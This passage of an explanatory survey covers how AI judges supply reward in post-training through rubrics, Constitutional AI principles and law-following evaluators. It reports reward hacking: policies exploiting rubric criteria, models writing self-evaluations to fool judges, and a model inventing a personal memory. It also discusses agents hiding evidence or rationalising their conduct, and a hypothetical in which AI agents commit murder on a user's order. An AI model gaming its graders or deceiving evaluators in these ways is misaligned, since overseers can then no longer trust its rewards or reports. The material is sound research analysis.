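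Early in training, the policy also learned to exploit certain criteria, so Huang and colleagues studied answers with suspiciously high rewards and wrote an extra rubric to penalise the tricks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that other models have written long evaluations of their own work to fool a rubric judge.

One of the Ant Group rubrics shows how much an omission can matter. It describes a plain narrative style, with items for calm acceptance, understated emotion and sensory detail, and an instruction to treat any hint of artificiality as a serious failure. A user asked the trained model when it had felt most alive, and it answered with a first-person memory of the alpine wind. The rubric has no item on whether a story is true, so inventing one does not lower the model's score.

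*Rubric Anchors* has had at least one outside test. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that the *Rubric Anchors* model gained on several open-ended benchmarks but lost ground on IFEval and IFBench, which test instruction-following. The paper's own method writes a rubric for each prompt and adds small programs for the requirements that code can check. Starting from the same Qwen model, it improved on every benchmark in the comparison. The team that ran the comparison also developed the winning method, but the result fits other work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study that used fixed checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open questions, and found that the mixture did better than either alone. This evidence suggests that rubrics work best as an addition to fixed checks,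 and that a developer gains little by using a judge for requirements that code can check, such as word counts.

All these rubrics stay fixed unless someone revises them. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Rubric-ARM, a system that uses reinforcement learning to train both the rubric writer and the judge. Both are small Qwen models. The writer reads a prompt and produces a rubric, which the judge uses to choose between two answers. If the choice matches the stored preference label, whichever model is being trained earns a reward.

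The judge and the rubric writer both begin by imitating examples from public datasets, then take turns training. The judge goes first, using rubrics from a frozen writer, and then the writer trains against the frozen judge. Xu and colleagues argue that this order matters because a writer that is still experimenting produces very noisy training signals. The alternating stage uses data from *OpenRubrics*, in which Liu, Xu and colleagues derived criteria by contrasting preferred answers with rejected ones.

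Rubric-ARM picked the preferred answer 74.8% of the time on average across benchmarks. An earlier system, whose writer and judge were trained separately, reached 70.1%, and the same small model without this training reached 58.9%. Xu and colleagues also report better policies when Rubric-ARM supplies the reward. To compute that reward, Rubric-ARM compares each new answer with the policy's default answer twice, once in each order, and awards half a point for each win. Using both orders reduces the effect of a judge's preference for whichever answer comes first.

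Their tables include a check on whether rubrics help judges in general. With one commercial model writing rubrics and another judging, accuracy averaged 71.3%, compared with 64.9% for a judge without a rubric. But on one set of everyday chat questions, the rubric lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 79.6%.

Rubric-ARM also changes what a rubric is for. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, the rubric states what the question requires, and an expert could read and dispute it. The Rubric-ARM writer earns reward whenever its criteria lead the judge to the preferred answer, even if nobody preferred the answer for those reasons. If the people or models behind the labels tended to like longer answers, the writer could earn reward with criteria that favour length.

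### What developers have disclosed

Some developers describe judges of this kind in reports on their own models. DeepSeek used its model as a judge before it published anything on rubrics. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that the model graded answers to open-ended questions by voting, and that using six votes instead of one raised its average on a benchmark for judges from 87.0% to 89.6%. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), DeepSeek researchers gave a judge some general criteria and told it to add specific ones for each question, with weights, before scoring. That paper reports research on judges and does not describe how the company trains its products.

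The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and writes reports, trained by reinforcement learning with a rubric judge as the main source of reward. The developers feared that rubrics derived from a user's request would only restate its wording and miss what the user had left unsaid, so they had a strong model write the rubric before the request. The model first wrote a hidden summary of a task together with a rubric, and marked each item as an explicit requirement, an implicit one or a mistake to penalise. It then wrote a user's request to fit the rubric and labelled the items again. The developers discarded examples where the two sets of labels disagreed, and a separate judge checked that the request, summary and rubric were consistent. This method gives the grader access to the purpose behind an invented request, but not behind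 a real user's request, for which nobody wrote a hidden summary.

Checking every item with a large model would have taken dozens of calls for each report, so the developers had a strong model score a set of reports and explain its scores, then trained a smaller judge to reproduce them. They observed that rubric quality often affected agreement with human experts more than the strength of the judge did.

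Other research agents learn from rubrics because long reports can't be graded against an answer key. *DR Tulu* trains one on weighted rubrics for each question and gives half credit when a report partly meets a criterion. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses the same weighted average as Gunjal and colleagues and combines it with smaller rewards for format, citations and tool use.

A vague criterion can be a safety problem when training agents. *RUBAS* (2026), which uses rubrics to train agents to behave safely, compares rubrics written by three models with a version revised by people, on 200 training examples. The human version was generally stricter, which suggests that the models' criteria were too lenient or too vague. GPT-5.1's rubrics were closest to the human version, with an average weighted error of 0.115. When GPT-5.1 wrote its rubrics five times, they varied by about as much (0.120).

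## The case for AI feedback from written principles

Writing a rubric for every task takes a lot of work, and the writer has to foresee the mistakes answers will contain. Supporters of written principles want to do this work once, by giving the judge a short list of general principles to interpret for each task, so that the same list also covers tasks nobody has thought of yet. The best-known version is Constitutional AI, from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

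Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train an assistant to handle harmful requests well without human labels for harm. The usual method relied on tens of thousands of human comparisons between answers, too many for anyone to read and summarize. A page of principles is short enough for anyone to read and dispute, and developers can change a principle without collecting new human labels. Bai and colleagues add that developers cannot avoid choosing some principles, even if they leave them unstated.

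### From a principle to a reward

In the first stage, a model critiques and rewrites its own answers. In one example, the prompt was a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model, which had been trained only to be helpful, recommended an app. When instructed to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, it wrote that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy. When instructed to rewrite the answer, it advised against the hacking. The model repeats this critique and revision four times per prompt, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. Another model is then trained to imitate the revised answers.

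The second stage produces the reward:

1. The model from the first stage writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A separate feedback model receives both answers and one randomly drawn principle, and chooses the better answer. One principle asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
3. The probabilities that the feedback model gives the two options, such as 0.7 and 0.3, become the label for that pair.
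4. A preference model learns from these labels to give any single answer a score. Its training data combined 182,831 comparisons of this kind with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.
5. The policy trains by reinforcement learning, with the preference model's score as its reward.

The preference model never sees the principles. It has to pick up what they require from the labels, and since each label reflects only one principle, it learns a kind of average. Suppose three principles bear on the same sort of pair, and under them the feedback model prefers answer A with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The preference model's error is smallest when it gives A the mean, about 0.67. Under the usual formula

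probability that A is better = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

A then scores about 0.7 points higher than B. The third principle narrowed the margin, but nobody has decided whether it should have determined the outcome in this case.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, and it almost never evaded a question. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of AI feedback, because the crowdworkers had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the other model's human labels came from a period when the instructions probably rewarded evasion. Some of the gain may therefore come from stating the aim better rather than from using AI labels.

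Policies trained for too long answered harmful prompts too harshly, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies. Rewriting some principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to help, though Bai and colleagues judged this only by reading samples. Someone had to notice the problem before it could be fixed, because the reward did not reflect it.

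### One principle or many

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested how general the list of principles could be. Their specific list had four principles for each of five traits, including stated desires for power and for self-preservation. Their general list had nine phrasings of one instruction to the feedback model, to prefer what is best for humanity. In the cleanest comparison, they used the same prompts and pairs of answers with both lists, so only the principles differed.

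They then tested how often the preference models scored a harmless answer above a risky answer to the same question. One question asked whether the assistant would say that it ought to shape the political and economic world to serve its own goals. On some traits, the general list did nearly as well as the specific one. It did worst on insistence on a self-identity, where the harmless answer scored higher nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is only tenuously connected to the good of humanity. On two broader tests of harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty, the general list did better than the specific one.

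Crowdworkers rated a policy trained on the general list almost as helpful and harmless as one trained on principles about particular harms, and the general-list policy expressed much less desire for power.

The general list was less general than its slogan implied, because three of its nine phrasings refer to the AI's own interests or desires, which is close to naming the traits in the test. The list also worked for detecting these traits only with a preference model of 175 billion parameters, the largest tested. The questions measured how a model describes itself, which is easier to judge than whether an agent has done its work.

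In the rubric experiments described earlier, generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question. This may be because some answers take specialist knowledge to judge. A judge can recognise a wish for power without any special facts, but it needs them to recognise the right first dose of bicarbonate. A principle such as "reward work that does what the task was for" would leave the judge to supply everything specific to the task.

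OpenAI has also trained models on written rules. Its rule-based rewards use detailed rules to teach a model which behaviour is acceptable. In its deliberative alignment method, published in 2024, the judge receives the written policy. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes this method as seeming to extend AI feedback to models that reason before they answer. A judge with the policy can apply its exact words to an answer, which a preference model trained on labels cannot do, but it still has to interpret those words.

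### How far judges disagree about one principle

He and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a conversation in which GPT-4 played an elevator controller bound by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm by doing nothing. The model had been told that a deadly virus was spreading and that everyone must stay where they were. When a couple asked for the lobby, it locked them in to keep them safe. Told later that time had passed, it let them out because further confinement might do more harm. The same law applied both times, but it did not specify how to weigh the virus against the confinement.

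To measure such uncertainty, they ask several interpreters whether the same conduct complies with the same rule, and calculate the entropy of the verdicts:

disagreement = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of judges who gave verdict y. When all five judges on a panel agree, the entropy is 0. A four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97, close to the maximum of 1 for an even split.

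He et al. took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023, reworded them as requirements ("Your response must ...") and had five open models judge real chatbot conversations against them. For 20 of the rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one on equal treatment and one requiring the answer to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they were not unanimous in more than 85%. Five judges deciding by coin toss would fail to be unanimous about 94% of the time.

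The rewording probably raised these figures. Constitutional AI has a model choose which of two answers better fits a principle, while He and colleagues had judges decide whether a single answer satisfies it. A reply about a spreadsheet formula doesn't address humanity's benefit, so each judge had to decide whether that omission violates the principle. But a similar problem arises in Constitutional AI, because the method draws principles at random without checking whether they apply to the conversation.

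### Instructing the judge and rewriting the rule

He and colleagues tried to reduce disagreement among judges by telling them how to interpret the rules. They wrote twelve instructions based on the methods of courts, including one to read a rule narrowly by its text and one to read it broadly by its purpose, and tested them on the five most disputed rules. Judges without any such instruction disagreed the most, or close to the most, on all five. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule on humanity's benefit.

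Judges can agree more often without grasping a rule's purpose. If every judge followed the instruction to read narrowly, they might disagree less while applying only the letter of the rule, which a fixed check can do with less computation. Without instructions on how to read, all five models tended towards the broad reading on average, though most read some rules narrowly. Experiments on text and purpose address whether the models find the right purpose when they read broadly.

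The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. He and colleagues gave a small model examples of conversations that had divided the interpreters and asked it for ten revisions of the rule. They kept the revision that produced the least disagreement and repeated the process until the gains became small. They also trained a rewriting model with GRPO, using the reward

(1 − β) × (1 − average disagreement) + β × (1 − edit distance)

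where the edit distance measures how many characters have changed and β sets how much that counts. The table paraphrases the best revisions of five disputed rules. The figures are average disagreement on 5,000 conversations that played no part in the rewriting.

| Original requirement | Revised requirement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
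| Respect privacy, independence, family and property | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, religion and expression | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

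These reductions, from 72% to 95%, are large, but the twelve interpreters were all one model, Qwen2.5-32B, given twelve different instructions. The figures therefore measure agreement only among one model's readings, and judges built by different companies might still disagree about the new wording.

The first three revisions turn a duty into a prohibition. A soup recipe does not oppose torture, so a strict reader could fail it under the original rule, but no reasonable reader would fail it under the new one. If a user praises torture and the policy replies with a neutral description of it, the reply probably satisfies the new rule and breaks the old one. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and for each chosen revision most saw no substantial change in meaning. Yet a policy trained on the revised rule would have less reason to object to the user's praise.

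The measure cannot detect such a loss, because interpreters who all misread a rule in the same way also score 0. The penalty for edits is a weak safeguard, since adding the word "not" changes very few characters. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes verdicts more consistent but does not guarantee that the verdicts match the rulemaker's intent. Guaranteeing a match would require evidence of that intent from outside the rule.

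### Joining principles to decided cases

Caputo, a legal scholar, thinks that decided cases could supply such evidence. He argues that telling a model to be just tells it very little, because the model interprets the word from its training data and nobody can predict how it will apply the word in a new situation. Kundu and colleagues concede this about their own experiment. As Caputo quotes them, the general principle leaves its interpretation "to AI systems themselves", and that interpretation will depend on culture, language and era.

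Caputo's argument draws on the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who described judging as two steps. A judge first asks which readings of the law fit past decisions, then chooses the one that shows the law in its best moral light. Caputo compares the first step to pretraining, in which a model learns patterns from large amounts of text, and the second to Constitutional AI, in which principles select among the outputs the model could produce. In Dworkin's account, precedent has already narrowed the readings before the second step, and the judge has higher-order principles for cases where values conflict. Constitutional AI's principles, however, all have the same rank, and no body of rulings shows what any of them has meant in practice.

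Caputo proposes ranking some principles above others to decide conflicts between them, and pairing each principle with human decisions on a varied set of cases. To collect the decisions, he suggests adapting an experiment in which Anthropic asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a model. A language model would write sample cases for the principles people chose, and the participants would say how each case should come out. People who start from different principles may still agree on the result. Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar Caputo relies on, calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, and Caputo would treat such results as fixed points for the judge.

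The prime-number task shows how this might work for a judge of task intent. Suppose the principle is "reward programs that solve the problem, not just its tests", and that people have ruled on two programs. They rejected one that stored the five expected answers and accepted one that stored every prime below 10,000 and computed the rest. A new program stores every prime below 10,000 and returns an empty list for anything larger. It has the same table as the accepted program but, like the rejected one, computes nothing beyond what it stores. The rulings help only if the judge knows which similarity matters, and to know that, it has to return to the principle and consider whether the program solves the problem.

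Caputo makes the same point in general terms. Any two cases are alike in countless ways, so deciding which similarities matter requires principles, and those principles get their content from cases. Dworkin conceded that a judge's working sense of the law is partly instinct, so even his ideal would not make verdicts fully predictable.

The proposal remains untested. Caputo writes that experiments must show which of these combinations improves training. He describes a University of Washington project, with which he now collaborates, that uses legal questions posted online. Experts identify the facts that matter in each question, a model writes variations that change those facts, and members of the public judge how an AI should respond. When he wrote, nobody had trained a language model on the results. The policy would also learn to satisfy the cases themselves, so a poorly chosen set could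 teach it which superficial features the accepted programs share.

### Contested words

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) object to the assumption that a principle has one right reading for the judge to find. They define "ambiguity collapse" as a model settling on one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally decide. Defining the term in the prompt solves only part of the problem, because the boundary of "harmful" remains vague even after someone has decided that it includes emotional harm. Rubrics have the same problem. They cite an OpenAI rubric for grading political bias that relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints", which different political traditions understand differently.

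Gur-Arieh and colleagues read the results of He and colleagues in the opposite way. The judges disagreed about what benefits humanity in 85% of conversations, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues take this as evidence that reasonable people disagree too, and that the rule leaves a moral choice to the model. If all the judges agreed, the choice would still have been made for everyone, and it would be harder to notice. They also describe a study in which models asked for "unbiased" answers consistently ignored differences between groups, although some conceptions of fairness require attention to them. The verdict then looks like a neutral application of the rule, and no identifiable person has to justify it.

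How much this matters for training agents depends on whose purpose the judge must interpret. "Humanity's benefit" has no single author whom a developer could ask, but a coding task usually does, and a judge that misreads what that person wanted has made a mistake. Gur-Arieh and colleagues exclude terms that have one clearly correct sense in context. Their objection applies again where the author never decided the point, because a judge that must return a score then makes the decision for the author. This happened with the altered software test, which concerned behaviour the task description did not mention.

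The form of the reward makes this worse, since a single number cannot show that the answer depends on what someone meant. Constitutional AI preserves some doubt by using probabilities as labels, which Bai and colleagues found worked much better than labels of 0 or 1. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, it became almost certain of one option, and they had to limit its probabilities to between 40% and 60% to get good results. A label of 0.55 trains the preference model to favour one answer only slightly, but the developer can't learn from it which word was in dispute.

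Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest rewarding models for expressing uncertainty, and having judges compare a new case with decided examples, much as Caputo proposes. They also describe a content-moderation system in which a model applies several paraphrases of the same policy to each case. If the verdicts differ, the case goes to the people who wrote the policy, who may then clarify it. A developer could test each task this way before training, and either ask the author of a disputed task what it was for or leave the task out. This is practical only if disputes are fairly rare. For the two most disputed rules that He and colleagues tested, sending every split verdict to a person would mean sending more than 85% of the conversations.

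## The case for evaluators that apply the law

When language-model judges disagree about a principle such as "humanity's benefit", only the company that wrote it can say which reading is right, whereas courts can settle disputes about a statute. Some legal scholars and AI researchers therefore want AI systems to follow the law, and much of their argument also applies to the judge that supplies reward. A law-following evaluator would consult statutes and court rulings, instead of a company's list of principles, to decide whether an agent's conduct is legal.

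O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that agents in high-stakes settings, especially in government, should serve their users only within the law. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". In one scenario, a president secretly orders a team of military cyber agents to kill a senator, and the agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A human soldier would have had a duty to refuse. A grader that checked only whether the agents had done what the president wanted would give them full reward, so judging agents by the user's purpose gives no protection when that purpose is criminal.

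### Why the law rather than a company's principles

O'Keefe and colleagues cite an example from early 2024, when Google tuned its Gemini image generator to show a wider range of people. The generator drew a racially diverse group when asked for German soldiers of 1943, and it refused to draw white couples but drew couples of other races. Critics accused Google of building its employees' politics into the product. O'Keefe and colleagues think some critics went too far in rejecting alignment work altogether, but they accept that a small group of developers should not choose controversial values for everyone else. In a republic, they argue, law has more legitimacy than any other single source of values, because elected legislatures pass it and independent courts can strike it down.

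Proponents also claim that law has practical advantages. People largely agree on where to find it (constitutions, statutes, regulations and court decisions), while no list of moral principles is as widely accepted. Legal rules also tend to be clearer than ethical maxims, and there is an accepted procedure for settling their meaning when it is in doubt.

In their survey of the field, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) share Caputo's complaint that company principles offer little help when they conflict and few decided cases to learn from. OpenAI's rules for its models illustrate the principle "uphold fairness" with only a few short scenarios. Kolt and colleagues note, however, that the companies' documents are growing longer and more detailed, and that Anthropic's 2026 revision tries to deal with conflicts between values. The law's advantage here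 may therefore not last, although the companies' documents would still lack a democratic author.

Applying the law does not automatically give a model a court's authority, however. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a textbook by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that the law is legitimate only when its interpreters are democratically appointed or open to democratic criticism. He concludes that human decision-makers must remain part of the process. This is a serious problem for a model that judges agents during training, because it may issue many thousands of verdicts that nobody appeals, and its interpretations would lack the legitimacy of the law it applies.

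The law also covers only part of what a developer wants. Kolt and colleagues describe it as a lower bound, because it encodes a small part of a community's values and gives no guidance on many questions. Laws can be unjust too, and they think a well-aligned system should refuse to carry out laws that support slavery or genocide. In training, the law's narrowness would be the more common problem. A program that stores the five expected lists of primes breaks no law, so a judge that checked only for illegality would accept it.

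### From coded rules to a model that reads statutes

Earlier proposals for law-following machines resembled fixed checks. Programmers would translate a few legal rules into code, and the machine would apply them to the letter. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that many legal scholars doubted this could work, because legal language is too open to interpretation.

Even a speed limit is hard to code. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce simple speed limits. Run on the same driving data, the programs differed significantly in the number and type of tickets they issued. Each program applied its own rule consistently, so the disagreement came from the programmers' readings of the law. A fixed check of legal compliance would base every reward on one such reading.

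O'Keefe and colleagues base much of their case on language models' ability to read the statute itself. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time and gave a correct analysis 79.7% of the time. Models recalled the relevant rule correctly only 59.2% of the time, but a judge could partly avoid this weakness by looking up the law. These figures are old, and O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that GPT-5 scored almost 20 points higher on LegalBench than GPT-3.5 and that OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in law school exams.

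Most such tests measure whether a model can do legal work. Kolt and colleagues distinguish this from whether an agent obeys the law while doing another task, for example by avoiding fraudulent claims when it writes an advertisement. They found few evaluations of whether agents obey the law, and several of those cover only a narrow area, such as the European Union's data-protection law or its AI Act.

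### Testing agents for compliance

O'Keefe and colleagues do not expect trained agents to follow the law by default. Current training methods often fail to produce the behavior developers intend, so an agent may break the law even when its developer and user both want it to obey. Even with better training, an agent that reliably does what its user wants will break the law if the user wants it to.

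The main remedy O'Keefe and colleagues propose is a test before deployment. In some high-stakes settings, an agent would have to reach a minimum score for legal compliance before anyone could use it. They are most confident about this requirement for government agents, because officials often have immunity, which makes lawsuits and prosecutions a weak deterrent. They are unsure about private companies, and suggest that a lighter rule might require developers to disclose which laws their agents are instructed to follow and how reliably the agents follow them. The test does not yet exist, and they write that someone would first have to establish a technical way to measure whether an agent follows the law well enough.

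A test used once before release is harder to game than the same test used as a reward, but Kolt and colleagues warn that even benchmark scores can mislead. A developer who works to raise the score may produce a system that finds loopholes or breaks the law in ways the test does not detect. They recommend also having people deliberately look for conduct the benchmark misses. If the legal judge supplied the reward, the policy itself would search for loopholes, over many more attempts.

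The evaluator also needs a way to decide hard cases. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting an AI system rely on its own reading of the legal materials, but worry that it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing to have the system predict how a court would rule, since this ties its decisions to a human authority. But some rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely to come before a court, so there would be no ruling to predict.

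A prediction of how a court would rule must also exclude some things that would change the verdict. Conduct does not become lawful because the agent could bribe the judge, hide the evidence or obtain a pardon. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the task to that of an American federal court that must predict how a state's highest court would rule. The federal court may consider the state court's past decisions but not the fact that one of that court's judges takes bribes. Without the same restriction, a training judge would reward an agent that broke the law and concealed the evidence well.

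Another problem is telling whether an agent is making a good-faith effort to follow a reasonable interpretation of the law or only offering a rationalization, and reinforcement learning would make this harder. If the judge reads the agent's legal explanation before scoring the agent, a persuasive argument earns a higher reward whether or not the agent had that argument in mind when it acted. The judge could look only at the conduct, but many laws depend on intent, and the explanation may be some of the best evidence of intent available.

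### Text or purpose

Two judges could apply the same statute and still reward different behavior, depending on how they read it. Among human judges, textualists and purposivists disagree about how to read statutes, and moving from company principles to law does not end that disagreement. In August 2025, more than 40 scholars met in Cambridge to discuss law-following AI (LFAI). The proceedings include the question "Should an LFAI be a textualist or a purposivist?" but do not answer it. They conclude that developers will have to make explicit choices about interpretation and be comfortable with machines applying those choices automatically and on a large scale.

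Legislators often write broad rules expecting officials to enforce them selectively, and some workshop participants feared that automated compliance would apply rarely used rules in ways nobody intended. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never exceeds the speed limit, even in a medical emergency. A textualist judge would reward the car for staying under the limit with a dying passenger. A purposivist judge might accept the speeding, but it would first have to decide whether the limit exists only to prevent accidents, and how much risk to other drivers the passenger's life justifies.

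Kolt and colleagues list the interpretive method among five decisions that a developer must make before aligning a system with legal rules:

| Decision | Examples of the options |
|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Where the system operates, or where its developer or user is |
| Areas of law | Private law such as contracts and torts, or public law such as criminal law |
| Interpretive method | Textualism, originalism and formalism, or purposivism and intentionalism |
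| Assurance | Probable compliance, or a formal guarantee |
| Enforcement | Technical measures, or legal sanctions |

The survey does not choose between the methods of interpreting the law, and its stated aim is to accommodate conflicting legal theories. This is reasonable for a survey, but a developer training an agent has to choose a method. A judge without instructions will still interpret the law in some way, probably broadly if it behaves like the models He and colleagues tested.

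Kolt and colleagues describe how purposive reading might work. In their example, a user asks an AI system to identify the people behind anonymous social media accounts from public information, and the system's only instruction is to "respect privacy". Those words do not settle whether combining public facts invades anyone's privacy. The system would compare the request with similar decided cases and infer what the instruction was meant to protect. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers could train systems on examples of legal reasoning and test whether the systems use its methods.

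They also worry that a system will obey a law's wording while defeating its purpose. One of their answers is for AI systems to accept the law as a standard for their own conduct instead of obeying only to avoid sanctions. They also point to existing rules that restrain literal reading, such as those barring judges from absurd interpretations and lawyers from frivolous claims. But they think current systems cannot do the moral reasoning that interpreting a law by its purpose sometimes requires, and they call legal reasoning ability one of the main bottlenecks.

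Under a textualist judge, the policy can earn reward through loopholes in the wording, as it can with a test suite. A purposivist judge closes those loopholes but makes the law's purpose open to argument, so the policy may learn to describe that purpose in whatever way justifies its conduct. The purposivist judge is better only if it rejects such arguments more reliably than the wording rules out loopholes.

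Using one judge everywhere is also risky. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that if one district judge could change the law for every law-following AI, that judge's idiosyncratic philosophy would spread to all of them. Scoring every training attempt with a single model would have a similar effect, because the policy would learn only that model's interpretations.

### Legal standards and the spirit of an instruction

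Nay's proposal comes closer to judging whether an agent did its task. He treats a user's instruction as an incomplete contract because it can never list every situation the agent will meet. When human contracts have gaps, the law fills them with standards such as "reasonable" or "fiduciary". A fiduciary, such as a trustee or investment adviser, must legally act in another person's interests. Nay argues that an agent told to act as a fiduciary could use the many court decisions about what fiduciaries should have done to follow the spirit of its instructions.

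Nay's example is an AI financial adviser that repeatedly satisfies its instructions but fails its client. Told to maximize the client's expected wealth at retirement, it takes enormous risks. Its designers then tell it to maximize the probability of a comfortable minimum, and it builds a fortune on paper that loses almost all its value when the client tries to sell. He adds that a more capable adviser might cause a plane crash after betting that the affected shares would fall.

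The table below applies different graders to four possible plans in this story. The last column starts with the wealth score, subtracts 2 if the adviser broke its fiduciary duty, and shows in brackets the resulting GRPO adjustment for the group.

| Plan | Paper wealth reaches the target | Judge applying criminal law | Judge applying fiduciary duty | Wealth score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
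| Sound investments that the client can sell | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (+1.51) |
| Holdings that lose their value on sale | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 (−0.90) |
| Profits from a plane crash it caused | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 (−0.90) |
| Sound investments that fall short after a market crash | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 (+0.30) |

The criminal-law judge flags only the plane crash. The fiduciary judge also flags the worthless fortune, because it considers what the client needed the money for. It accepts the sound plan that fell short, since fiduciary duty mostly concerns the adviser's loyalty and care and does not guarantee a result. A developer would therefore have to combine its verdict with some measure of success. Multiplying the two scores would give 0 to both the sound plan and the plane crash, so training would discourage them equally, whereas the penalty gives them different scores.

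To test whether models understood fiduciary duty, Nay turned U.S. court opinions into thousands of labels and measured how often the models' answers matched them. OpenAI's newest model in January 2023 matched the labels 78% of the time, its previous release 73%, and a model from the company's 2020 GPT-3 paper 27%, which was worse than guessing. Nay takes the improvement as a sign that models will understand legal standards better as their general ability grows.

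The progress is large, but 78% accuracy would be a weak basis for reward. A pass/fail grader with that accuracy would have a J of 0.56 in the earlier formula for random errors if it erred equally often on good and bad conduct. Systematic errors would do more harm. Nay did not train an agent on these labels, and he presents the test as an early step towards "reinforcement learning with legal feedback".

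### Settled answers and open cases

Nay's test measures a model's agreement with answers that courts have already given. A court may have thought hard about a statute's purpose when it decided the case, but scoring a model against that decision is a fixed check in which a program compares two answers without weighing the law again.

Training on such labels would have the strengths of other fixed checks, and anyone could trace a label to the ruling behind it. It would also have their limits. The policy would learn to say whether described conduct was lawful, which is a different skill from acting lawfully while building a website or managing money. Labels would also exist only for cases that someone has already decided.

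A purposive judge would be useful in cases that nobody has decided. It would receive the statute and a record of the agent's actions, work out what the statute was meant to achieve, and decide whether the actions defeated that aim. Its output might be the same 1 or 0 that a label would give. A model trained only to reproduce labels might reason this way too, or it might have learned only which superficial features usually accompany a violation, and high accuracy on familiar cases would not show which it had done. Nay says that AI systems would learn standards from past legal applications and would not need adjudication to settle their meaning. If so, such a system would apply the meaning that courts had given a standard by the time it was trained, and it might have little to guide it in a case unlike those the courts had decided.

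The workshop proceedings note that judges often deliberately leave parts of their reasoning out of court opinions. A model trained on opinions may therefore learn the published justification without learning why the judge found it convincing. The proceedings also describe a technique that lays out a legal argument as a graph in which each step has its own source of law or reason. A language-model judge that produced such a graph would give people something more specific to check than a verdict, though a plausible graph would not prove that the model had reached its verdict that way.

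Some evidence suggests that models can apply an open-ended standard much as people do. In one study described in the proceedings, models and people judged whether someone had been negligent in not taking a precaution. Legal scholars mostly hold that the answer should depend on the precaution's cost and how well it works, but both the models and human jurors gave more weight to how common the precaution was. This is more encouraging for a model judge meant to predict a jury's verdict than for one meant to apply the standard as scholars understand it. Other comparisons in the proceedings found cases where models and people differed, sometimes depending on the model.

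Some training may already use a model's opinion about legality, in a much cruder form. O'Keefe and colleagues quote an instruction in Anthropic's 2023 constitution to choose the response "least associated with planning or engaging in any illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". In the method of Bai and colleagues, the feedback model would see that instruction but no statute, jurisdiction or earlier ruling. The instruction therefore refers to the law but supplies none of the legitimate sources or settled meanings that are supposed to make law a better standard.

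In their 2026 survey, Kolt and colleagues describe no agent trained on the verdicts of a judge that interprets law by its purpose, though such a system may exist outside the survey. They name post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, as one place to build in legal methods, but they only propose using purposive reasoning there. In their published work, the main supporters of purposive legal judges base their argument on the qualities of law and on tests of legal skill, and do not yet have results from training.

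## The case that a judge is only another proxy

Rubrics, principles and statutes give a judge better material to reason from. Some researchers object that the policy doesn't learn from this material, because training uses only the verdict. On this view, a judge of task intent is a proxy, just as a test suite is, and if the policy can trigger an error in the judge's verdict, training may teach it to do so.

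The objection applies even to an accurate judge. A judge could be right about 98% of the policy's work today and still wrongly approve a kind of answer that the policy rarely writes. If that kind of answer earned reward, training would make it more common, and the judge's accuracy would fall even though the judge had not changed. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

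### Rising reward, falling quality

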